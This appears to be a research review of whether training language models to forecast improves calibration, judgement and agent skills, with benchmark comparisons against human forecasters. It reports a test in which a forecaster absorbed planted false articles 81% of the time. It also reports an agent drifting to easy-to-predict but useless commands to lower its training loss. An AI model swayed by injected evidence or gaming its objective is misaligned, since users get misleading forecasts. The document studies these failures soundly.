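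Ye and colleagues did separate the effect of better evidence from the effect of better probability estimates. Their system, AlphaBet, trains GLM-4.5-Air to search for news, read articles and run calculations before giving a forecast. The model forecasts each event at several dates before it resolves, using only articles available at the time, and AlphaBet scores every forecast against the outcome. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events and 3,965 combinations of event and date.

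The Brier score used here adds the squared errors over all possible answers, so a yes-or-no question scores twice as much as under the usual formula, but lower is still better. On 230 events from March to May 2026, training improved the score from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668. Training on several dates improved the score by a further 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help.

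To find the source of the gain, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had retrieved. They then asked four models to forecast from each set without searching, and again with no articles.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles the untrained model found | Articles the trained model found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.725 | 0.623 | 0.612 |
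| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.763 | 0.649 | 0.638 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The trained model's articles improved every forecaster's score by 0.011 to 0.016. When both models used the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one. So about four-fifths of the gain came from better probabilities and the rest from better evidence.

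The trained model was already 0.035 better with no articles to read, which is more than half of the improvement in its probabilities. This suggests better default guesses, such as more realistic base rates or less overconfidence. The other 0.024 or so looks more like better weighing of evidence, which people would call judgement, but it is less than half of the total.

Training on prepared evidence can even make a model do less research. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air by OpenForecaster's method, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, compared with 12.4 for the untrained model. Its Brier score on the 230 events worsened to 0.765, although its results on FutureX improved. OpenForecaster's training prompts always included the relevant passages, so the reward did not encourage the model to keep searching.

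Better tools and instructions can replace some of the training. Ye and colleagues put the untrained GLM-4.5-Air into Murphy's forecasting system, and it scored 0.671, almost the same as after training on single dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger general model, scored 0.624 with no special forecasting training. All of these systems did worse than Polymarket's bettors. On average, the trained AlphaBet model put about two-thirds as much probability on the true outcome as the bettors did, and the untrained one put about half as much.

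### How AI compares with people

The best AI forecasters are usually systems that combine several steps or models, and they may involve little or no special training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes one from the company Cassi, which splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters it, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to combine them. Another company, Torchcast, mixes models it has trained itself with commercial ones. Good results from such systems are weak evidence that forecasting training works, because the systems also benefit from rapid improvement in general models.

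How much software is built around a model affects how well it forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a Claude model with a news search came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and AI systems. It was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on most questions. An AI system from the company Preseen came third in the same contest, behind two humans, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but the leaderboard is public.

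Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots (automated forecasting systems) answer the same questions. The score below is the bot team's average lead over the professionals per question, so a negative score means the professionals did better. The intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*.

| Season | Bot team's lead | 95% confidence interval |
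|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | not significant (p = 0.935) |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a gap of 0.26 is tiny compared with how much results vary between questions. The two teams were about level, although the result doesn't rule out a modest advantage for either side. The best individual professionals still did better than the best bots, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. The bot team's result also depended on choosing good bots, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

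The Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have consistently outperformed others in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value for a difference was 0.41, so there was little evidence that either was better. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. These questions often involve judgement about one-off events, whereas the benchmark's other questions are about data series such as share prices.

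In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison. The superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, largely alone and with few chances to update. They normally work in teams and revise often, and Good Judgment says a randomised trial found that teams beat individuals. The company's Warren Hatch adds in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the newer models and the superforecasters had no questions in common.

 

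The institute uses a statistical adjustment to account for the gap. It acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market. The institute had earlier found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. *The Copier Line* compares 527 ForecastBench entrants with the prices they saw, and finds that 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to improve a Brier score, but it adds nothing to what people already know and doesn't help with decisions that have no market.

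Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but its objections to ForecastBench are sound. The objections apply less to Metaculus, where people and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment replies that Metaculus's professionals are not certified superforecasters and that the contest's questions are short-term. It also cited the professionals' large lead over bots, but that lead had disappeared by spring 2026. The best AI systems are now about as good as strong professionals on short-term questions. Nobody has run a fair contest between these systems and a full team of superforecasters on the questions governments and companies bring to such teams.

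### How much room is left above the best humans?

AI forecasters could level off near the best humans because much of the future is unpredictable, or they could go well beyond. Daniel Reeves expects them to become only slightly superhuman in the next couple of years. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, Reeves compares most predictions to forecasting next month's weather. Reeves and several co-authors compared prediction markets with very simple statistical models of American football, baseball and cinema takings, and found the markets only slightly more accurate. If two good teams are nearly equal, even an excellent forecaster can't do much better than giving the favourite a 60% chance.

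Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* puts the chance that AI will far surpass top humans at forecasting at about 70%. It argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep results uncertain. In Reeves's sports data, the markets' Brier score was 0.04 better than always answering 50%. On Metaculus, the professionals' score is 0.13 better than that baseline, so they have already removed about three times as much uncertainty as the sports data suggest is possible.

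The post then estimates the limit by analogy, on a scale where an average person scores about 0, a professional forecaster 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it reaches 56. If it improves by as much as Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, improved on ordinary superforecasters, it reaches 65. A comparison with chess gives 85. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that was going to happen, forecasters at these three levels would on average say 54%, 56% and 62%.

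For a well-calibrated forecaster, those figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19 on questions where the market scores 0.25. The lowest estimate is a gain of 0.02, which is too small to detect reliably with a hundred questions. The analogies are loose, and the post describes its arithmetic as rough and done with help from AI, so the numbers mainly illustrate what a moderate improvement would look like. Reeves's evidence has the opposite weakness, because we can infer little about wars or new technology from sport and cinema takings.

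The limit probably varies widely by subject. Astral Codex Ten suggests that someone who truly understood AI and economics could know almost everything there is to know about whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050, while no amount of understanding would reveal who will win a match between equal teams. The post also predicts that a forecaster that much better than the market would be better at designing policy and at noticing dangers nobody thought to ask about. This assumes that forecasting skill transfers, which none of the post's estimates test.

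## Does forecasting training improve anything besides forecasting?

Training a model to forecast one set of subjects usually improves its forecasts on others. It can also make the model's confidence more accurate on questions that aren't about the future, such as those about facts and science. There is much less evidence that it helps the model answer more of those questions correctly.

### From one kind of forecast to another

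The FutureWorld models, which trained on yes-or-no questions about the next day or so, improved in most subjects after eight days. Han and colleagues conclude that training strengthened a general ability to gather information and reason. The improvement was too broad for the models to have learned about only one topic. But they could also have improved in many subjects by looking up betting odds or being less confident about dramatic outcomes, and neither habit requires better reasoning.

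Transfer between question formats is harder. The Tübingen group found that training on open-ended questions alone didn't help with yes-or-no ones. Shuffling its 52,000 open-ended and 2,000 yes-or-no questions together would have left fewer than ten yes-or-no questions in each batch of 256. The group instead put the yes-or-no questions in separate batches at the end, and *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes this separation as crucial. The finished model beat some much larger ones, including DeepSeek-R1, on 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, though GPT-OSS-120B did much better. A model that had learned a general sense of how likely things are shouldn't need so much separate practice on yes-or-no questions.

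The small overall gain in logical consistency on events up to 2028 was also uneven. The model got much better at recognising that if A implies B, B is at least as likely as A. But it got worse at negation on both measures, and worse at "A or B" on one of them.

This pattern could arise partly because the trained model gives lower probabilities overall. Suppose a model used to give an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening, and now gives 55% and 20%. The two should add up to 100% but add up to only 75%, so the model has become less consistent. Suppose instead that it used to give A a 50% chance and "A and B" a 60% chance, although "A and B" can't be more likely than A. Halving both numbers shrinks the error from 10 percentage points to 5 without making the model any better at reasoning about combined events. The published averages fit this explanation but don't establish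 it.

The source of the questions matters too. The developer whose training on market prices generalised poorly got its best results from two versions trained on a wide variety of resolved questions, including personal ones such as whether someone would regret a decision. This suggests variety helps, but the developer also improved the model's tools and changed other parts of the data, so the effect of the personal questions is unknown. One version of the model entered live Metaculus contests in March 2026 and won a few hundred dollars, which suggests what it learned on the imitation internet still worked on the real one.

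### Confidence on questions about facts

The Tübingen group also gave OpenForecaster8B three tests that don't involve forecasting. SimpleQA has short factual questions that are hard for language models, GPQA-Diamond has difficult science questions, and MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects. With no news articles to consult, the model was better calibrated on all three than the original Qwen3-8B.

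This is real transfer, since the model had trained mostly on naming people and places in the news and became better at judging its own answers to science questions. However, the group claims only better calibration. Neither the main text nor *Curating the Future*, the 2026 conference version of the paper, claims that the model answered more of these questions correctly. An earlier conference abstract for *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* went further and said that the training reduced hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact. The current version says that people can use the improved calibration to reduce them.

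A model can also learn this kind of calibration from questions that aren't about the future. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, rewarding it for correct answers and for accurate confidence. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but they had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They then tested it on six other sets of questions, covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

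The table shows averages over those six sets. "Ranking" is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Rewarded only for correct answers | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating its confidence | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
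| Rewarded for correct answers and accurate confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

Calibration transferred much better than accuracy. The last model's accuracy rose 22 percentage points on HotpotQA, from 39.7% to 62.1%, but only 3 points on the other tests. Damani and colleagues describe accuracy on those tests as roughly unchanged. The model's calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.03 on HotpotQA. On the other tests it fell by almost half, to 0.21, which is still large.

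The ranking column is the most encouraging evidence for supporters. The ranking score rose from 0.54 to 0.68, which couldn't have happened if the model had merely lowered its confidence in everything, because that wouldn't change the order of its answers. The model must have become better at telling which of its answers were right. This is part of good judgement, because someone who knows when they are likely to be wrong also knows when to look something up or ask for help.

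Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons why this ability might carry over to other subjects. The model writes about its doubts before stating its confidence, which it can do on any subject. It also has to keep adjusting its confidence during training as its answers improve, which might make the skill more robust. And because the same model produces both the answer and the confidence, it can use what it worked out while answering to judge how confident to be.

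Better calibration can also come with lower accuracy. In a second experiment, Damani and colleagues trained models on 15,000 mathematics problems. They first trained one version on 500 written examples of how to analyse uncertainty. That version had the best calibration on subjects outside mathematics, but its accuracy on them dropped significantly, possibly because the initial training erased some of what it had learned before.

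### Fewer false answers without more knowledge

More accurate confidence is useful even if a model learns no new facts, because the model can decline to answer when its confidence is low. The Tübingen group suggests answering "I do not know" whenever the model gives its answer a probability below 10%.

Suppose a model answers 100 obscure questions and gets 20 right and 80 wrong. Before training, it states 60% confidence in every answer, so the rule removes none of them and the user receives all 80 wrong answers. After training, it gives the same 100 answers but states different confidence levels. It states 80% confidence in 20 answers, of which 16 are right, and 5% in the other 80, of which 4 are right. The rule now removes those 80, so the user receives 16 right answers and 4 wrong ones.

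| Stated confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | Correct answers given | False answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0.32 | 0.40 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% for every answer | 0.16 | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 80% for 20 answers, 5% for the rest | 0.07 | 0 | 16 | 4 |

False answers fall by 95% and correct ones fall by four, but the model still has the right answer to only 20 questions. In the middle row, calibration is perfect and the Brier score has halved, but the rule can't separate correct answers from false ones. Lowering the cut-off has no effect, and raising it above 20% removes every answer.

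Real models would benefit less. The ranking score in the last row of the example is 0.875, while Damani and colleagues' model scored 0.68 on new subjects. Confidence can also help in choosing between several attempts at the same question. Damani and colleagues found that giving more weight to answers the model was more confident in could improve accuracy. In both cases the benefit comes from making better use of answers the model could already produce. Hearing "I do not know" is better for someone seeking advice than hearing a confident mistake, but it doesn't help them decide.

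### New knowledge or better reporting?

The training records of OpenForecaster8B contain examples of both kinds of change. One question was which country would face a newly announced 25% US tariff by July 30, 2025. Partway through training, the model answered South Korea with 60% confidence. Later it answered China with 30% confidence. Both answers were wrong, but its score rose from −0.36 to −0.09 because it was less confident.

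Another question was who would give Harvard a week to produce records on its exchange visitors. The original model answered Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, with 95% confidence, because the articles described similar demands from her. The trained model used the question's background section, which mentioned the secretary of state, and correctly answered Marco Rubio with 70% confidence. This looks like better reasoning, but the trained model did worse on a third question. The original model correctly named Victoria as the Australian state in the path of a storm, and the trained model changed the answer to Queensland. The group selected these examples, so they don't show how common each change is.

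Low confidence can also hide poor reasoning. OpenForecaster8B had to predict when New York City would certify the results of its June 24, 2025 mayoral primary. It reasoned that certification usually takes two to six weeks, or between July 8 and August 5. It then answered August 15, outside its own range, with 20% confidence. The correct date was July 15, but the low confidence limited the penalty to 0.04.

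Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, looked for information in forecasting models' internal activity that the models' stated confidence leaves out. They mainly studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, which was trained from the same Qwen3-8B model and on the same public questions as OpenForecaster8B. Without changing the model, they trained probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal activity, to predict whether its answer would turn out to be right. They also probed two GLM models that they had not trained to forecast.

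| Model | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated confidence | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B (trained to forecast) | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The trained forecaster was still overconfident. Its answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right only 44% of the time. But its stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, so simply rescaling those numbers might fix most of the overconfidence.

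In the GLM models, the probes were better at both calibration and ranking. So these models' internal activity held information about which forecasts were likely to be right that their stated confidence didn't fully reflect. This fits the view that forecasting training largely teaches a model to express information it already contains. But the comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and design and the GLM models received better-chosen articles. When Sarfati and colleagues removed responses whose reasoning revealed the answer or its probability, the probe's ranking advantage was still clear for GLM-4.5-Air but not for GLM-4.7-Flash.

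The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from mathematics. Sarfati and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards both correct solutions and accurate confidence, and measured ranking on 580 answers to competition problems. The probe's ranking score rose from 0.894 to 0.929. The best measure that didn't use internal activity, based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words, rose from 0.752 to 0.865, so most of the improvement was in the outward signal. Sarfati and colleagues warn against concluding that the model's internal knowledge stayed the same, because the probe and the model were trained on overlapping problems.

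If forecasting training teaches a better way of reasoning, the written reasoning should affect the forecast. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger forecaster, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by making it answer without reasoning first. On 67% of questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model gave most often after reasoning. Its confidence was also nearly the same. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it in 4% of cases and settled on the same wrong answer in 72%. The correct answer was usually not among the possibilities the model was considering, so the problem was missing knowledge.

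This weakens the hope that the model learns careful reasoning it can apply elsewhere. The training might still have improved its immediate answers, which would matter because people with good judgement also recognise many situations immediately. The model's written reasoning also isn't always a reliable guide to what drives its forecast. The researchers removed news articles from the smaller model's prompts one at a time and found 460 cases in which the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of them, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance.

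The smaller model also relied heavily on the articles it was given. It was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and about 30% of the time when they didn't. To test whether it could recognise bad evidence, the researchers added one misleading article, written by a Claude model, to the prompts for each of 489 questions. The forecaster cited the fake article and changed its forecast accordingly on 81% of the questions, and mentioned the article but resisted it on only 15%.

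Believing four out of five planted stories shows poor judgement, whatever the Brier score. The model probably believed them because its training prompts contained ordinary news articles, so training did little to teach it to doubt what it read. Without the same test on the original Qwen3-8B, we can't tell whether forecasting training made the model more or less gullible.

In their experiment with exchanged articles, Ye and colleagues also traced most of AlphaBet's improvement to better probabilities. Together, the studies suggest that today's forecasting training mostly changes how models set and report probabilities, with a smaller improvement in how they find and use evidence.

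### The missing experiment

No published study appears to test whether forecasting training makes a model better at planning or giving advice. Comparing a trained model with the original wouldn't be enough to show better judgement, because the training also gives the model practice in reading news and stating its confidence, and teaches it how often questions resolve No. Any of these might improve its results on another task.

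A better experiment would make several versions of one model and give the trained versions the same number of questions and amount of compute.

| Version | Training | What it would suggest if this version did as well as the forecasting version |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Questions about future events, with rewards for correct answers and accurate confidence | |
| Known facts | The same rewards, with questions about things that had already happened | Questions about the future have no special benefit |
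| Shuffled outcomes | The forecasting questions, with their outcomes randomly exchanged | The benefit comes from base rates and practice with the format |
| Correct answers only | The forecasting questions, with no reward for accurate confidence | The benefit doesn't depend on learning calibration |
| Separate correction | None, but a program adjusts the original model's confidence using the same outcomes | Training only changed how the model reports its confidence |

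The shuffled version needs yes-or-no questions. If 30% of them resolve Yes, it can learn to predict 30%, but it can't learn from the outcomes to base that prediction on the evidence.

All five versions and the original model would then take the same tests. Ordinary exam questions would measure accuracy and calibration separately. Prompts with planted false articles would show whether a model had learned to question its sources. For planning, each model could run a simulated business for a year, with a program counting the money left at the end. A model that could predict events but not choose between actions would do badly at this.

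Testing whether forecasting training improves advice would require a randomised trial. People facing real decisions, such as whether to change jobs, would consult one of the models without knowing which. They would say beforehand what result they hoped for, and the researchers would check months later whether they had achieved it, to avoid judging the advice by how pleasing it sounded. If 50% of people succeeded with the original model's advice and 55% with the forecasting version's, the trial would need about 1,560 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The researchers might therefore have to test only the original, forecasting and known-facts versions.

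If supporters are right, the forecasting version should beat the known-facts version on planning and advice. If it beats only the original model, and only on calibration, then sceptics are right about current methods. Following thousands of people for months would be harder than training the models. Training the four versions three times each would take about 12,000 hours on H100 chips if each run took as long as OpenForecaster8B's, compared with the estimated 20,000 hours the Tübingen group used on its whole project.

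## Does the success of next-word prediction show that prediction generalises?

Language models get much of their ability from being trained to improve a prediction score. Before any reinforcement learning, developers train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous amount of text. The model learns a good deal of translation, chemistry and programming this way, without separate training in each. This is the best precedent for the hope that training a model to forecast events will make it more capable in general.

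The score, which developers call the loss, is an average over all N tokens in a text:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, based on all the tokens before it. The loss is the logarithmic score with its sign flipped, so lower is better.

In the sentence "Ann had 12 eggs and used 5, leaving 7," a model that predicts from token frequency alone might give the final "7" a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 10 bits. A model that has learned enough grammar to predict a number might give it 1 in 50, for a loss of 5.6 bits. A model that can subtract might give it 90%, for a loss of 0.15 bits. Learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia would lower the loss in the same way in a sentence that names the capital. Text covers almost every subject, so a model that keeps lowering its loss eventually has to learn many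 different things.

The pressure to learn any one skill is weak, though. In an article of 1,000 tokens with one subtraction in it, learning to subtract lowers the average loss by only about 0.0055 bits. Memorising common sums would do nearly as well on a small set of texts, but much less well on a huge and varied one.

Another advantage of next-word prediction over event forecasting is that predicting how a text continues is the same task as writing it. A model that can predict a good doctor's reply to a patient can therefore also write the reply. An event forecast is only a probability, which somebody still has to turn into a plan.

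### Compression and test scores

Any next-token predictor can serve as a compressor. A program assigns short codes to likely tokens and long codes to unlikely ones, so better predictions make smaller files. For example, a token with a predicted probability of 1/8 takes 3 bits.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, used this to compare 31 public models. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, and compared these figures with the models' average scores on 12 tests of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost a straight line, with a correlation of −0.93 (−1 would be a perfect line). Scores typically differed from the line by about 3 percentage points, even though the models came from many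 organisations and differed in design and training data.

This is strong evidence that compression and test scores go together, but it doesn't show what would happen to a model trained to predict one narrow kind of text. Larger models with more training tend to be better at both. The relationship also depended on how well the text matched the test, and was much weaker when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with the compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with the compression of code. By the same logic, a model that gets better at predicting the news should improve most on tasks that need the same knowledge.

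The study also covered only base models, which have finished next-token training but not the later training that turns them into chatbots. Models are usually trained to forecast in that later stage.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predict where planets will be. Isaac Newton later explained those patterns with laws of force and motion that apply to many other problems. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws.

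Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The model had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for solar systems it had never seen accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

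According to Newton, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained the model a little further to output this force for planets in our solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. A model that had already learned Newton's law should need few examples, but the forces it predicted were badly wrong.

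The researchers then trained the model on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them nonsensical. Three of the five leave out the distance from the sun, including one in which the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they ran the same test on a comparison model that received the true masses, velocities and positions, the search recovered Newton's law for every sample.

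Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a model given only positions can hardly tell a heavy planet from a light one. But that doesn't easily explain why distance was missing from the formulas. In a broader test, Vafa and colleagues trained the model on 100 small sets of made-up quantities that depended on masses, positions and velocities. The model often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

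The model probably didn't learn Newton's laws because it could predict every position without them. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so Kepler's patterns were enough. A forecasting model could likewise get an excellent score from base rates and rules of thumb, without any understanding that would help with a new kind of problem.

The board game Othello shows more clearly how this happens. Vafa and colleagues trained models to predict the next move from a list of earlier moves, and about 90% of the models' top predictions were legal. When they trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that still allowed the same legal moves as the real one, because it had learned as much about the board as its original training task required.

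Models with similar prediction scores can also differ in how well they learn new tasks. The researchers compared five types of network that all predicted Othello moves well. They taught each one new tasks that depended on the board, such as saying which player had more pieces. The networks whose answers to earlier tests depended more consistently on the board also learned these tasks better. Two forecasting models with the same Brier score could differ in the same way, and the score wouldn't show which would be more useful for other tasks.

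### From predicting a computer to using one

The strongest recent evidence for the view that prediction generalises comes from AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, searching the web or using other software. In June 2026, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that training a model to predict what a computer would do made it better at using one.

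The researchers started with a 35-billion-parameter model that had already had ordinary training. In each exercise, it was given a record of someone's earlier actions and the computer's responses, followed by one new action, and had to predict the next response. For example, it might have to predict the error message from a faulty program. It reasoned in writing first but couldn't run anything. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on tasks where it had to act, often over many steps.

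| Test of acting | Setting included in prediction training? | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (typed commands) | Yes | 33.3 | 39.6 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 64.5 | 67.9 | +3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (harder software tasks) | Yes | 42.2 | 47.4 | +5.2 |
| WideSearch (collecting facts from the web) | Yes | 33.4 | 46.2 | +12.8 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital work) | No | 53.6 | 64.9 | +11.3 |
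| QwenClawBench (everyday digital work) | No | 39.8 | 49.4 | +9.7 |
| BFCL v4 (calling software functions) | No | 62.3 | 71.3 | +9.0 |

One task shows how prediction could help. The model had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting messages to it. Before training, the model wrongly predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking the recipient, and it kept changing the delivery settings until time ran out. After training, it correctly predicted that the server would check the recipient first, added the missing addresses to the list of known recipients, and finished the task. The predictions that the model wrote down before acting were right 78.3% of the time after training, up from 69.9%.

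This is transfer from prediction to action, which no published study of event forecasting has shown. But there are three reasons to be careful about the size of the effect.

The experiment has no comparison model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on another task, so some of the gains might have come from practice at long written reasoning on any subject.

The starting model was also weaker than it could have been. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports elsewhere that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model of the same size and family, scored 65.4 on Claw-Eval and 47.9 on QwenClawBench without this prediction training. The prediction-trained model scored about the same, with 64.9 and 49.4. So on these two tests, prediction training may have taught skills that more ordinary training also teaches.

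The unseen settings weren't entirely new, because the model had practised predicting the results of web searches and of requests to other software, and BFCL v4 tests both. Its biggest gain within BFCL v4 was 15.5 points on the web portion, while it gained only about 2 points on each of the two sets of simpler function calls.

In a separate experiment, Zuo and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning on data from terminals alone. A terminal is a window where a user types commands and reads text replies. The model's score for predicting terminal output rose from 32.8 to 47.0 on a 100-point scale. Its scores also rose in settings it hadn't trained on, from 52.0 to 63.5 for software engineering, from 20.2 to 32.0 for web search, and from 53.5 to 58.5 for requests to other software.

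This experiment measured prediction, not action. The gains in the other settings appeared within the first ten training steps, which is very early for a model to have learned much about how computers work. The model may have quickly learned how to approach the prediction task, such as how closely to follow the earlier responses. Another AI model scored each prediction by comparing it with the real response for accuracy, format, consistency, realism and completeness, so a better format alone would have raised the score. A model also can't learn from terminal data what a search engine will find about a film.

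### Learning to predict and act together

*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) combines prediction with training on actions. It starts from an argument by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that predicting a token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token".

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent that types commands into a terminal learns only from whether it completed the task. It uses the terminal's replies to choose its next command, but it isn't trained to predict them. ECHO adds a small next-token loss on those replies, so the model learns something about what its commands do even when it fails the task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate of an 8-billion-parameter model from 2.7% to 5.2%, and that of a 14-billion-parameter model from 5.2% to 10.8%. The test has 89 tasks, so the larger gain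 is about five extra tasks.

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the models better at acting but hardly changed how well they predicted the terminal's replies. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on 100 held-out tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%. With prediction training added, the rate rose to 63.7%.

Prediction also didn't teach the model everything it could learn from expert demonstrations. Shrivastava and colleagues compared ECHO with first training the model on about 15,000 demonstrations by a stronger AI model. ECHO provided almost all the benefit of the demonstrations on tasks similar to its training tasks, but only about half on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They suggest that the other half came from learning strategy, such as what to try first, how to divide up a task and when to stop. These are parts of good judgement that a forecasting score doesn't reward.

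*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) includes the controls missing from *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Some versions of the model also learned to predict the result of each action. In one control, they shuffled the results so they no longer matched the actions, and in another they replaced the results with random tokens.

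| Training | Success on ALFWorld | Success on WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| With prediction of real results | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| With shuffled results | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| With random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| With real results and the standard next-token loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the gain disappeared when the results didn't match the actions, so the model must have learned something from the connection between them. Some of what it learned carried over to other tasks. After training only on household tasks, the version with prediction succeeded on 10.8% of WebShop tasks, and the version without it on 5.7%. The benefit was smaller for larger models, and only about one percentage point on questions that required searching for information, with the same reinforcement learning method.

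The last row of the table is a reason not to treat better prediction as the goal. The standard loss pushes hard on tokens that the model can't predict, such as product codes. If the model gives the correct token a probability p, the strength of the push is 1 − p, or 0.99 when p is 1%. Lu and colleagues used a different loss, with a push of p(1 − p), which is only 0.0099 in that case. They also stopped training on a token once its probability passed 20%. Their loss is based on the gap between p and 1, so it is not a proper scoring rule. It helped the model act because it concentrated training on things that the model could learn but hadn't yet learned.

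ECHO used the standard loss and still improved, perhaps because it gave prediction a weight of only 0.05, while Lu and colleagues used weights of up to 1. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the weight to 0.2, training sometimes collapsed. The model ran commands whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful for the task.

They also tried training on prediction alone, starting from an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with ECHO. At best, scores rose by 3.8, 5.2 and 10.0 percentage points on three sets of tasks and fell by 3.9 points on a fourth. For the two sets of unfamiliar tasks where scores rose, the researchers kept only attempts in which every command was valid. They think prediction helps most when the computer's replies point directly to what the agent should do next. World events seldom give such clear feedback on a decision.

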